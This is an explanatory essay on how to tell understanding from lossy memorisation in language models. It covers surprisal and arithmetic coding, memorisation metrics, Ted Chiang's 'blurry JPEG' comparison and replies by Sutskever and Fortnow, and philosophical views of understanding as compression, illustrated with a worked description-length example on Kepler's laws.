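# Telling understanding from lossy memorisation in AI systems

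## What the question asks

Neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, learn from far more data than they can store, so they keep only a compressed, partial record of it. A correct answer may come from something like a grasp of the subject, or from an inexact copy of a text in the training data. Researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart, and some doubt that they are sharply distinct.

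Examiners have the same trouble with people. Suppose two students are asked why winters are cold. One has almost memorised a friend's notes and rewords them to say that the Earth's axis tilts, so in winter sunlight strikes the ground at a shallow angle and for fewer hours. The other has thought about a tilted ball going round a lamp, and writes nearly the same sentence. Both get full marks because both answers are true. But the answer is short and easy to reword, so the examiner can't tell from the script how either student arrived at it.

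A follow-up question might help. If the examiner asks what the seasons would be like with an upright axis, the second student can work it out, but the first can answer only if the notes covered it. If they did, the examiner still can't tell the two students apart. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *Why We Care About Understanding* that a student can get a perfect exam score without understanding, and that crediting a student with understanding means predicting success on problems that weren't in the exam.

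The same holds for AI systems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) discusses a multiple-choice item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and nobody could work out that label without having seen it before. School arithmetic problems are less clear. A system that has seen three may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern, and the final answer looks the same either way.

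### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. To train one, software first splits a very large collection of writing into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A formula called the loss then scores this prediction. The loss is higher when the network gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. An algorithm adjusts each of the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The process then repeats with more text.

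This procedure doesn't require memory or understanding in particular. A model can lower its loss on a famous poem by storing the poem word for word, or by learning a rule of grammar that also lowers its loss on other sentences.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on sample instructions with good answers and on human judgements of its replies. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. The puzzle about blurred copies concerns these weights, so it doesn't cover a chatbot repeating what a user typed ten minutes ago, because that text is still in the chatbot's current input.

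The loss has a natural unit. The surprisal of an event is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/4 and "piano" a probability of 1/1024. The surprisal is 2 bits if the text continues with "mat" and 10 bits if it continues with "piano". A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero. The standard training loss is the average surprisal per token. Most software uses a different base for the logarithm, which changes only the unit.

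Bits are also the unit of file size. A good code gives expected events shorter labels than unexpected ones, and can label each event in roughly as many bits as its surprisal. So someone who predicts a text better can store it in less space. In Queloz and Beckmann's example, anyone who spots the pattern in "ABABAB" can replace the string with the instruction "Repeat AB".

### Exact and approximate copies

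Compression is lossless if the original can be restored exactly, and lossy if it can be restored only approximately. For example, suppose a string of a thousand letters alternates A and B, with three misprints. Storing the rule and a list of the misprints is lossless. Storing only the rule is lossy, because the restored string has three wrong letters. Another lossy scheme might keep every tenth letter and fill the gaps with copies of it. Every tenth letter is a B, misprints aside, so the restored string would be almost all Bs. Only the first of these lossy schemes preserves the alternating pattern, so knowing that compression is lossy isn't enough to know what it has kept.

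Lin calls the weights of a language model a "lossy, biased compression of the training data". The full data cannot be recovered from them, but the model can reproduce some training passages word for word, or nearly so, which is called verbatim memorisation. The usual test prompts the model with the start of a passage and compares its output with the rest of the original. *Hubble* (2025), a project that trained a family of models to study memorisation, uses the first 50 tokens as the prompt and compares the next 100.

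Lossy memorisation is harder to define. The model retains particular training examples in approximate form and reproduces them reworded or blended. The measured amount depends on how close a match must be to count. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared two criteria on a small model, an exact match and a high score for shared runs of words. Under the second, about three times as many sequences counted as memorised, reaching 7.2% in a collection of computer code and 1.9% in a collection of chatbot conversations.

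Shared wording is still a fairly strict criterion for memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses Zeng and colleagues' distinction between verbatim, paraphrase and idea memorisation. In idea memorisation, the output contains information that came from a training text rather than the prompt, perhaps condensed and without the original wording. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models also patch memories together from several partly overlapping training texts. Some traces of training texts never show up as recitation. The *Hubble* researchers put only one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training data. Once that version had appeared as few as four times, models began to give it the higher probability more often than chance.

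Broader criteria for memorisation, though, also produce more false positives. A sentence may resemble a training text because it is the obvious thing to write. A model that completes "We apologise for any" with "inconvenience" may not be relying on any one letter of apology. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) makes this objection to measures that treat a highly probable continuation as a memorised one.

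Researchers can test for memorisation by training a second model without the text in question. The text counts as memorised only if the first model reproduces it and the second does not. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applies this test to programs, and there the second model also produced many near-verbatim matches. Either it had seen almost identical code elsewhere, or the code was so conventional that the model could predict it from the context. Only the difference between the two models' output is evidence that the first memorised the particular samples. The test is good but expensive, because it takes a second round of training, and outsiders can seldom run it on a commercial model.

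### Generalisation, and why it is compatible with memory

A system generalises when it succeeds on cases absent from its training data by using regularities that hold beyond that data. To test for this, researchers usually split their examples in two, train the system on one part, and measure its performance on the other. A system that has only stored its training examples should do badly on the held-out part.

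This works only if the held-out cases are new. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats a passage as unseen only if the training data contain nothing within a chosen distance of it, so removing the passage is not enough if a lightly edited copy remains. That standard is difficult to guarantee for models trained on much of the web. The presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination. A model's failure to reproduce a passage is also weak evidence that it hasn't stored the passage, since another prompt might have brought it out.

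Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks able to fit entirely random labels still generalised well from real ones. Theorists had long treated memorisation and generalisation as rivals, reasoning that a learner that could store anything would have no need to find a rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) counts the 2017 result among the experiments that overturned this expectation.

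Using a language takes both rules and memorised facts. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, give the example of English verbs, where a rule turns "jump" into "jumped" but "went" has to be learned separately. Outside language, addition follows a rule, but the capital of France has to be memorised. In their mathematical model, each training example is a random point labelled plus or minus. A hidden rule sets most of the labels and a coin toss sets the rest, and the learner is not told which labels are which. They measure how often the learner gets the coin-toss labels wrong when it sees those points again, and how often it misapplies the rule to new points.

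With a tenth of the labels random, a learner that could only draw one straight boundary had no setting that kept error reasonably low on both the random labels and new points. A more flexible learner reproduced the random labels almost perfectly and still applied the rule well to new points, because it had enough capacity to store the exceptions without losing the rule. The task is far simpler than language, but the result shows that evidence of memorisation is not automatically evidence against generalisation.

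The mixture can occur inside a single answer. To say how many years separate the storming of the Bastille from the fall of the Berlin Wall, a model must have stored the dates 1789 and 1989, but it may then subtract one from the other. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, looked for such mixtures in models that repair damaged text instead of predicting the next token. Within one sequence, the models restored some tokens with near certainty and remained unsure about others. Pham interprets the near-certain tokens as recalled, but grammar alone can also make a word nearly certain.

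In Pham's work on image generators, as the training set grows past what a model can store, some of the model's images blend several stored examples and match none of them. These are lossy memories by the definition above, but Pham also sees them as the first signs of the ability to produce something new. So there may be a middle ground where the same output can fairly be called both a blurred copy and the beginning of generalisation.

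### Three meanings of "understanding"

The other half of the question is no clearer, because people use "understanding" for at least three things.

Some people use "understanding" to mean a robust ability, one that still succeeds when conditions change. Others mean an internal model, a structure inside the system that mirrors relations in the subject matter and that the system uses to make predictions about it. Queloz and Beckmann contrast a new driver, who has learned to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic who can trace the heat to a faulty thermostat that blocks the coolant. The mechanic's model explains why the mechanic copes with unfamiliar faults. An ability can also rest on something other than a model. Queloz and Beckmann note that Achilles was formidable in battle mostly through reflexes and strength. Freeborn likewise ties understanding to an adequate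 internal model, and treats understanding as a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at the bottom of the scale.

Still others mean conscious or meaningful comprehension, which involves being aware of what a sentence means and connecting its words to things in the world. Lin says current models have a good deal of functional understanding within limited domains but lack the human, experiential kind. Two people may therefore disagree about whether chatbots understand even if they agree about everything the chatbots can do.

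Different evidence is relevant to each meaning, as a standard psychological test illustrates. In the test, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is away, and the test-taker must say where he will look for it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this story to distinguish what different methods can establish about a model that answers "blue".

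Behaviour is direct evidence about ability, but one correct answer is weak evidence, because the Maxi story is famous and the system may have memorised it with its solution. Varying the story gives a better test. If the cupboard doors are transparent, for example, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, and the right answer changes. Success across many such variations supports a robust ability. It also makes an internal model more likely, but doesn't prove there is one. Failure needs interpreting too, since a child who has the ability can still get the answer wrong by misreading the question.

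To test for the internal model, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given fact from that activity, to test whether the network encodes where Maxi believes the chocolate is separately from where it is. However, the probe may have learned the task itself, or it may have found information that the network never uses. Researchers can address the second problem by changing the encoded belief from blue to green. If the answer changes too, it probably depends on that belief. These experiments require access to the model's weights, so most use small models and narrow tasks.

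Searching the training data can help assess the rival explanation by showing whether the data contained a story close enough to Maxi's for the model to copy. The search cannot show how the model produced its answer, because a model may work out an answer that it could also have recalled.

None of this evidence settles whether a system is conscious. Researchers have no agreed measure of consciousness to look for inside a network, and a model's reports of experience are weak evidence because it has learned from so much human writing about experience. Behaviour and internal structure can provide better evidence about whether a model's words have meaning, but only after one has decided what meaning requires.

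In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller put forward a version of the sceptical position, which *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises. They argued that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however large the system becomes. On this view, fluent answers show skill in recombining text, and the errors models make when a familiar problem changes slightly reveal a lack of understanding.

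Some people argue that AI systems understand to some degree, because a network has to build models of what a text is about to predict it well enough, and such models amount to some understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who took this view in 2023 but conceded that no widely accepted scientific test distinguishes real understanding from the appearance of it.

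## Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG

Ted Chiang's essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) gives the best-known version of the view that a chatbot holds only a blurred copy of its training data. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. The essay, by a science-fiction writer, appeared in the *New Yorker* a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it begins by discussing a photocopier.

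In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The Xerox machine compressed scans by storing one image for patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three room labels as alike. If the labels had been smudged, people would probably have checked the original, but the wrong labels were sharp, which made the error harder to notice.

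Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet forever and wants to keep all its text on a private server that has only one per cent of the space needed. Lossless compression can't shrink the text that far, but with enough computing power, a program could find subtle statistical regularities in it and store those instead of the words. Nobody could look up an exact quotation, but the server could answer questions with the gist of the text. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this server, and that people overlook the blur because the output is always grammatical.

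Chiang compares the falsehoods that chatbots make up, called hallucinations, to the copier's wrong room sizes. A program that reconstructs a text after discarding 99% of it will invent much of the result. Image software fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours. Chiang thinks ChatGPT does the same with texts when it uses the style of the Declaration of Independence to describe a sock lost in the dryer.

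Chiang wrote that an approximation is all anyone will ever get from such a model, but models recite some training passages word for word. Lost information also doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong date, only why it can't give the right one. The copier had to print something in the box, but a chatbot could say that it doesn't know. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, listed this among the things still to be achieved.

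### The arithmetic example

Chiang also considers a counterargument. Since 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for lossless compression of Wikipedia text, partly because he thinks the best compression would come from understanding the text. Chiang illustrates this with a file of a million worked sums. Any compression program could shorten the file, but the shortest version would probably be the code for a calculator, which could restore every sum in the file and also do sums that weren't in it. Likewise, a program could use the law that force equals mass times acceleration to drop many words from encyclopedia pages on physics and restore them later.

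Chiang accepted this but denied that language models had got that far. GPT-3, the model OpenAI built ChatGPT on, nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but was right only 10% of the time with five digits. Few web pages contain sums such as "245 + 821", so it wasn't reciting memorised answers. But its errors suggested that it didn't carry the one, even though the web has plenty of explanations of carrying. Chiang concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

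Chiang argues that ChatGPT's essays on economics sounded as if it understood the subject because people judge it as they judge students. A student who recites the textbook may have learned nothing, so teachers take rewording as a good sign. ChatGPT is lossy, so it rewords its sources and looks cleverer than a lossless version, which would answer with quotations and look like a slightly better search engine.

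Chiang's point about rewording is good, but it only removes one piece of evidence for understanding. Both students in the exam on winter answered in their own words, though only one had thought the answer through.

Chiang's arithmetic example is out of date. Current models easily add five-digit numbers directly, by writing out the steps, or by calling a calculator program. Using a calculator reveals little about what a model's weights hold, but success with the other two methods doesn't fit the claim that the model never learned to carry.

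Chiang also proposed a test of the comparison. Re-saving a JPEG makes it worse each time. If a model's output became as good as the text it had learned from, and good enough to train new models on, the comparison would no longer apply. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. A month later Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems already produced most of the data for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. The scoring system had been trained on human judgements, so the models weren't learning from raw output alone. This meets Chiang's test only in part, but it weakens the comparison, because re-saving a JPEG doesn't involve scoring the copies and keeping the better ones.

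### Why a predictor is a compressor

Chiang uses compression as an analogy, but prediction and compression also have an exact mathematical connection. A method called arithmetic coding can use any model that predicts text to compress text without loss.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver have the same model, and the message is the three-token sentence "Cats chase mice". The sender starts with the line of numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a stretch as long as its probability. The sender keeps the stretch for "Cats", divides it in the same way among the possible second tokens, and so on. With invented probabilities, this gives:

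| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal | Stretch of the line | Binary digits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.25 to 0.5 | 01 |
| chase | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.25 to 0.375 | 010 |
| mice | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.34375 to 0.375 | 01011 |

The final stretch is 1/32 of the line. In binary, it contains exactly the numbers that begin 0.01011, so the sender transmits 01011. The receiver runs the same model and divides the line in the same way. Because 0.01011 falls in the stretch for "Cats", the receiver writes "Cats", runs the model again to get probabilities for the second token, and continues until it has recovered all three tokens.

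The code has five digits, which is the sum of the surprisals, 2 + 1 + 2. Each token shrinks the stretch by a factor equal to its probability, and each halving of the stretch costs one more digit. For a text of n tokens:

code length ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The stretches in the example line up exactly with binary fractions. When stretches don't line up, the code is one or two bits longer in total, no matter how long the message is.

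If the sentence had ended with "pianos", at a probability of 1/1024, the code would have needed 13 digits. A model that had learned nothing and gave each of 1,024 tokens the same probability would need 30 digits for either sentence. So training a model to lower its average surprisal is the same as training it to make files smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) attributes compression performance almost entirely to the quality of the model's predictions.

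A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding the letter "e" to a text makes the compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/8. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this method to make gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, fill in the missing halves of photographs. Gzip's results and a language model's were both incoherent, but gzip's were much noisier.

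Chiang's comparison is compatible with arithmetic coding being lossless, because he is describing the weights alone. The weights can't restore the text without the code, which supplies whatever the model's predictions leave open. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers about the prize, notes that any lossy compressor becomes lossless if one adds a table of its errors. The length of that table, especially for new text, therefore matters more than whether the compressor is lossy.

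### Counting the size of the model

Delétang and colleagues measured how far models that are now several years old could compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, of photographs and of recorded speech. The largest was Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The figures below give the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, with the compressor's own size added |
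|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, yet it beat PNG (58.5%) on images and FLAC (30.3%) on sound, the kinds of data those formats were designed for. Recall can't easily explain this, since stored web pages don't help predict the next pixel of a photograph. The model must have picked up regularities from the part of each sample it had already processed. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. The small network, which had trained only on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file, more than doubled the size of the photographs, so what it had learned from text didn't carry over to images.

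The last column includes the size of the model because the receiver needs the model too. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one-gigabyte file it is supposed to shorten. Its size should still count, because a program with the whole file stored inside it could predict every letter with a probability of 1, and the code for the file would then have zero length. Judged by surprisal alone, that program would get a perfect score. Adding the size of the model to the length of the code removes this advantage, and the total is called the description length. Delétang and colleagues found that, for each size of dataset, this total began to rise again once the model passed a certain size.

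The Hutter Prize counts the decompression program for the same reason. Entrants compress the same gigabyte of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues used. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about 11% of the original size, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. To show why understanding should help with compression, the prize's FAQ page gives an example in which words are deleted from an article on computer text. One deleted word is the number of types of reference. The article then names a numeric type and an entity type, so a reader can restore "two" by counting them.

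Huge networks can't win if their weights count towards the total size, but Hutter describes a way to avoid sending the weights. The sender starts with an untrained network, has it predict each piece of the file before training on it, and sends only the resulting code. The receiver repeats the same training, so the total includes only the code and the short training program. A network that merely stored what it had already processed would compress the file badly, because it would predict each new sentence poorly.

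### Sutskever's argument from prediction to understanding

Sutskever drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Chiang's. In a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he mentioned Chiang's article and agreed that models like ChatGPT compress their training data. But he called text "a projection of the world", since what people write depends on what they know, want and have been through. He argued that a network that only has to learn the statistical correlations in text will learn something about the process that produced them if it compresses them really well.

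Sutskever's example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says that the culprit is… He suggests that a model must have understood the plot to predict the next word well. He also cites earlier work at OpenAI, in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased.

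The mathematics of coding doesn't establish this conclusion. It ties the quality of a prediction to the length of a code, however the prediction was made. If a model's training data included a review that gave away the ending, the model could name the culprit from memory. Even with a new novel, solving the mystery shortens the code very little. With eight equally likely suspects, encoding the culprit's name takes three bits if the model is guessing, and a model that has worked out the answer saves those bits. But a novel of 100,000 tokens, at three bits each, takes 300,000 bits, so the solution shortens the file by one part in 100,000. Training does favour a model that can follow the plot, but a model could have an excellent average surprisal and still be very bad at working out who did it.

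The unit in the review network is better evidence, because researchers found it inside the network and nobody had labelled the reviews as positive or negative. It shows that a network trained only to predict text can come to represent something about the writer, though whether the writer was pleased or displeased is a very simple thing to represent.

Chiang and Sutskever disagree less than it appears, since both think that extremely good compression would take understanding. They differ over how far actual models had got, which no theorem about coding can settle. Sutskever has since become more guarded about them. In late 2025, he told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

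### Fortnow's frozen concentrate

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow also replied to Chiang, a week after the essay, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He accepted that models throw information away but disputed what kind. He proposed that all existing human writing is a random sample of what people could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate. When ChatGPT writes, it adds fresh randomness and produces something like the original. A JPEG has to restore one particular picture, whereas ChatGPT needs to produce only one of the many possible Wikipedia articles on a topic that would be as good as the existing one.

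Fortnow connects this to Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Such a program can have two parts. The first, p, describes a set of m texts that includes x, and the second is a number that picks x out of the set. Picking one item out of m takes log₂ m bits, so for a good choice of set:

length of p + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

The first term covers the pattern and the second covers arbitrary choice. If 1,024 sentences would open an article on tides equally well, recording which one the author chose takes ten bits. A model can drop those ten bits without losing any information about tides.

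Fortnow concedes that no algorithm can always find the best p, and that a usable p must also run quickly, so real systems will make mistakes. One reader replied that Chiang's comparison still holds if the "original picture" is the knowledge in the training data rather than its exact wording.

Both are partly right, because some details of a text are arbitrary and others aren't. An article could easily have opened with different words, but it could not have given a different area for a room and still been accurate. When a model fills in a plausible but false figure, it has treated a fact as an arbitrary detail. In Fortnow's terms, its set is too large and contains false articles as well as true ones. This explains hallucination more exactly than the JPEG comparison does, because it identifies which losses do harm.

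### What networks discard

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, tried to measure what language models keep and discard. They used a theory called the information bottleneck, which deals with three things: the text so far (X), the text that follows (Y) and the network's internal activity as it processes X (Z). The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that knowing Z saves in describing X, and I(Y;Z) is the same for Y. The best compression makes this quantity as small as possible:

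I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The network should keep as little information about its input as it can while retaining a given amount of information about what comes next. The number β sets how much weight each bit of information about the following text gets. The best policy is to discard everything when β is close to zero, and to keep everything that helps with prediction when β is very large. For instance, after "The keys to the cabinet", a network needs to keep the fact that the subject is plural, because the next word is probably "are" and not "is".

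To estimate these quantities, Conklin and colleagues compared the direction of each activity pattern with 100 random directions. They used the results to calculate how varied the activity was overall and how varied it was when the input was a particular token. The difference gives the mutual information. They then scored each model by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which reaches 1 when all the information kept about the input is also information about what follows.

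They traced this ratio through the training of OLMo2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published snapshots from different stages. At first the network gained information about the following text. Later, as its loss levelled off, it lost information about the input and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then wavered and drifted slowly away from the ideal. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.4-billion-parameter model from another family, Pythia, went through both phases. It had trained on less than a tenth as much text, so it had less to compress.

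Across 47 finished models, the ratio correlated (0.52) with average scores on six benchmarks, which included mathematics, science questions and reasoning about stories. Information about the following text alone had almost no correlation with the scores (0.08), so the better models seem to be the ones that keep less irrelevant detail. The ratio didn't predict how well models followed instructions, though. The average scores correlated more strongly (0.76) with how clearly a model's activity separated answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. These correlations don't show that compression caused the better performance.

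The method also has serious limits. It uses at most four tokens of context, and the correlation of 0.52 uses only one, although the models were processing passages of up to 512 tokens. It therefore can't measure anything that depends on following an argument across a paragraph. Conklin and colleagues also couldn't compute the true limit on compression for models this large, so they used the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) instead. No network can do better than this line, but the true limit may be stricter, so "optimal" here means close to a simplified ideal. They also acknowledge earlier work on simpler networks which found that generalisation doesn't necessarily require this kind of compression.

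The larger difficulty in applying this to memorisation is that Conklin and colleagues measured what a network's activity retains about the text it is currently processing, whereas Chiang was writing about what the weights retain of the training data. A lookup table that pairs each training passage with its stored continuation could discard everything about a passage except which continuation to print. It would score a perfect 1 on those passages even though it would be pure memorisation.

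Calling a model lossy doesn't show whether it understands or has memorised either, as with the string of alternating letters. If Chiang's file of sums contains a few misprints, a program that keeps only a calculator is lossy because it can't reproduce them. A program that keeps a hundredth of the sums and guesses the rest from those is lossy too. To tell the two programs apart, someone has to test them on a sum that was never in the file or look at how they work.

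## Two ways to shorten a table of planetary positions

Johannes Kepler found three laws that fit two decades of Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Queloz and Beckmann compare him with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand, abbreviating recurring terms until it fits into a much shorter book. Both compress the records, but Kepler could predict Venus's position on later days from a few observations, and the stenographer can't. The shorthand loses no information, so this difference isn't due to lossy compression.

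According to Kepler's laws, planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets further from the Sun take longer to orbit it. With these laws and a few numbers about an orbit, such as its size and how far it departs from a circle, anyone can calculate the rest of the path.

### A worked example of description length

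The two compressions can be compared by their description length, which can be written as:

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of the model M in bits, and L(D|M) is the length of the data D when encoded using the model. A model compresses the data if L(M) + L(D|M) is smaller than L(D), the length of the data written out in full.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a table gives the position of Venus on 300 successive nights, to the nearest minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree). A circle has 21,600 minutes, so 15 binary digits (bits) are enough to label a position. The wording around the number is the same every night and takes another 85 bits, so each entry takes 100 bits. The stenographer writes a 1,000-bit note that gives the wording once, then lists only the 15-bit positions. An astronomer uses the same note but adds 4,000 bits for Kepler's laws and the orbits of Venus and the Earth.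 The positions calculated from these are never more than a few minutes out, so each entry needs only 3 bits to pick one of eight neighbouring minutes.

| Method | Bits for the model | Bits for the 300 recorded positions | Total | Further bits for 1,000 new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw table | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Shorthand | 1,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 15,000 |
| Shorthand and laws | 5,000 | 900 | 5,900 | 3,000 |

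On the recorded positions, the shorthand alone gives the shortest total. The laws add 4,000 bits and save 12 bits per entry, so they don't shorten the total until the 334th night. On the new positions, the laws do five times better than the shorthand.

The shorthand shortens the new entries from 100 bits to 15, but only by making the wording more compact. Someone with no idea where Venus is would also need 15 bits to record its position. The astronomer narrows the 21,600 possible positions down to eight before looking at the sky.

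Description length alone doesn't show this. The astronomer's method saves 97 bits per entry, but 85 of them come from the wording. Knowledge of the subject accounts for only a small part of the compression, as with the culprit's name in a detective novel.

### The view that understanding is compression

Some researchers nevertheless think that understanding something is just compressing it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005) treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and the theory succeeds to the extent that the program is shorter than the facts. A program that just prints the facts is as long as they are, so it explains nothing. Chaitin traces the idea to Leibniz, who pointed out in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points. If a law can be as complicated as you like, any set of points follows some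 law, so you learn nothing by finding one.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives Newton's law of gravity as an example. Written as a short piece of code, the law greatly shortens any record of falling apples, even though it leaves out the quantum fluctuations of the apple's atoms. Schmidhuber regards the compressed version of some data as a simplified explanation of it, and calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery. He assumes that short explanations of the past usually help to predict the future. The stenographer's shorthand is an exception, because it shortens the table without helping to predict the position of Venus.

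The view's main defender among philosophers is Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*. He defines one person as understanding something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. He gives the example of a logic student who has crammed for an exam and can recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps. The teacher can't recite it, but can rebuild it from some basic facts, rules and rough strategies, and Wilkenfeld identifies understanding with this ability.

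Wilkenfeld can use the word "useful" to answer the stenographer case, since a person who asks about Venus has no use for Brahe's turns of phrase. One commentator objected that the account then depends entirely on usefulness and compression adds nothing. Wilkenfeld replied that understanding has to extend to new cases, so it matters how much a person can produce from how little. The reply is fair, but it relies on new cases as well as on compression.

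Wilkenfeld also discusses a set of 22 data points that follow a simple curve with some random error. A much more complicated curve can take fewer bits than the simple curve plus a list of all 22 errors. He concedes that the complicated curve then gives the better understanding to someone who cares only about those points, and he admits that this conclusion is hard to accept. The simple curve gives a better understanding of the world the points came from, because it predicts future data better. Most people would say that the complicated curve gives no understanding of anything, because it fails on the next point.

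### Connections, explanations and new cases

Most philosophers who write about understanding describe it as a grasp of how things are connected, and have said little about compression. Stephen Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, suggests that the ancient Greeks sought something like this, the ability to see how the parts of the world are systematically related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even understanding an isolated event involves connections. To understand why a coffee cup spilled, people connect the spill with something else, such as a knee that knocked the table. Jonathan Kvanvig, whom Queloz and Beckmann quote, stresses conceptual and explanatory connections between pieces of information.

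Others put more weight on what a person can do. According to Wilkenfeld's summary, Alison Hills thinks understanding requires the ability to follow, construct and modify explanations, and Henk de Regt thinks it requires the ability to recognise what a theory implies, often without an exact calculation. Someone who understands planetary motion can tell at once that Venus would take longer to go round the Sun if its orbit were larger, but the stenographer's notes would not help anyone work that out.

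These philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. In an example from Hills, a student learns from a book why Napoleon was a great general, and then a usually reliable teacher denies that he was one. If the student ignores the teacher, Hills thinks the student still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows it, because the teacher's denial has undermined the student's justification. Wilkenfeld agrees, and his definition of understanding requires only an accurate representation and the ability to use it.

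He also argues that the abilities on these lists are the ones a person needs to unpack a compressed representation. If so, the two approaches will usually identify the same people as understanding a subject, and the disagreement is about which feature is basic.

### Compression as a consequence

Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding comes first and compression follows from it, because whatever a person's mental model predicts doesn't have to be stored separately. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. On their definition, a system understands a domain if it has a model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress data from it. The understanding is deeper if the model is more compact, more accurate and wider in scope. Newton's laws are wider in scope than Kepler's, for example, because they can also be used to shorten a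 record of tides.

Which of the two comes first matters even if they always go together, because the same data can be compressed in several unrelated ways. A short file is evidence that somebody found a pattern, but it doesn't show what the pattern was in; the stenographer, for example, found one in Brahe's prose.

Queloz and Beckmann also write down what a learner is trying to do. Ideally, it would choose the model that makes this quantity as small as possible:

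L(D_future|M) + λL(M)

The number λ sets how much simplicity counts relative to accuracy. Learners don't have the future data, so in practice they minimise the same quantity for past data. They may then learn a coincidence in the past data that won't hold again. Queloz and Beckmann say a larger λ helps prevent this, because a model that fits every accident in the data tends to be long.

That advice helps against overcomplicated curves, but not with Venus. The shorthand is the simpler model, so raising λ from 1 to 2 increases its lead on the 300 recorded nights from 400 bits to 4,400. Preferring simpler models can therefore favour a model of the notation over a model of the planets. More observations correct this, because the laws save bits on each new observation.

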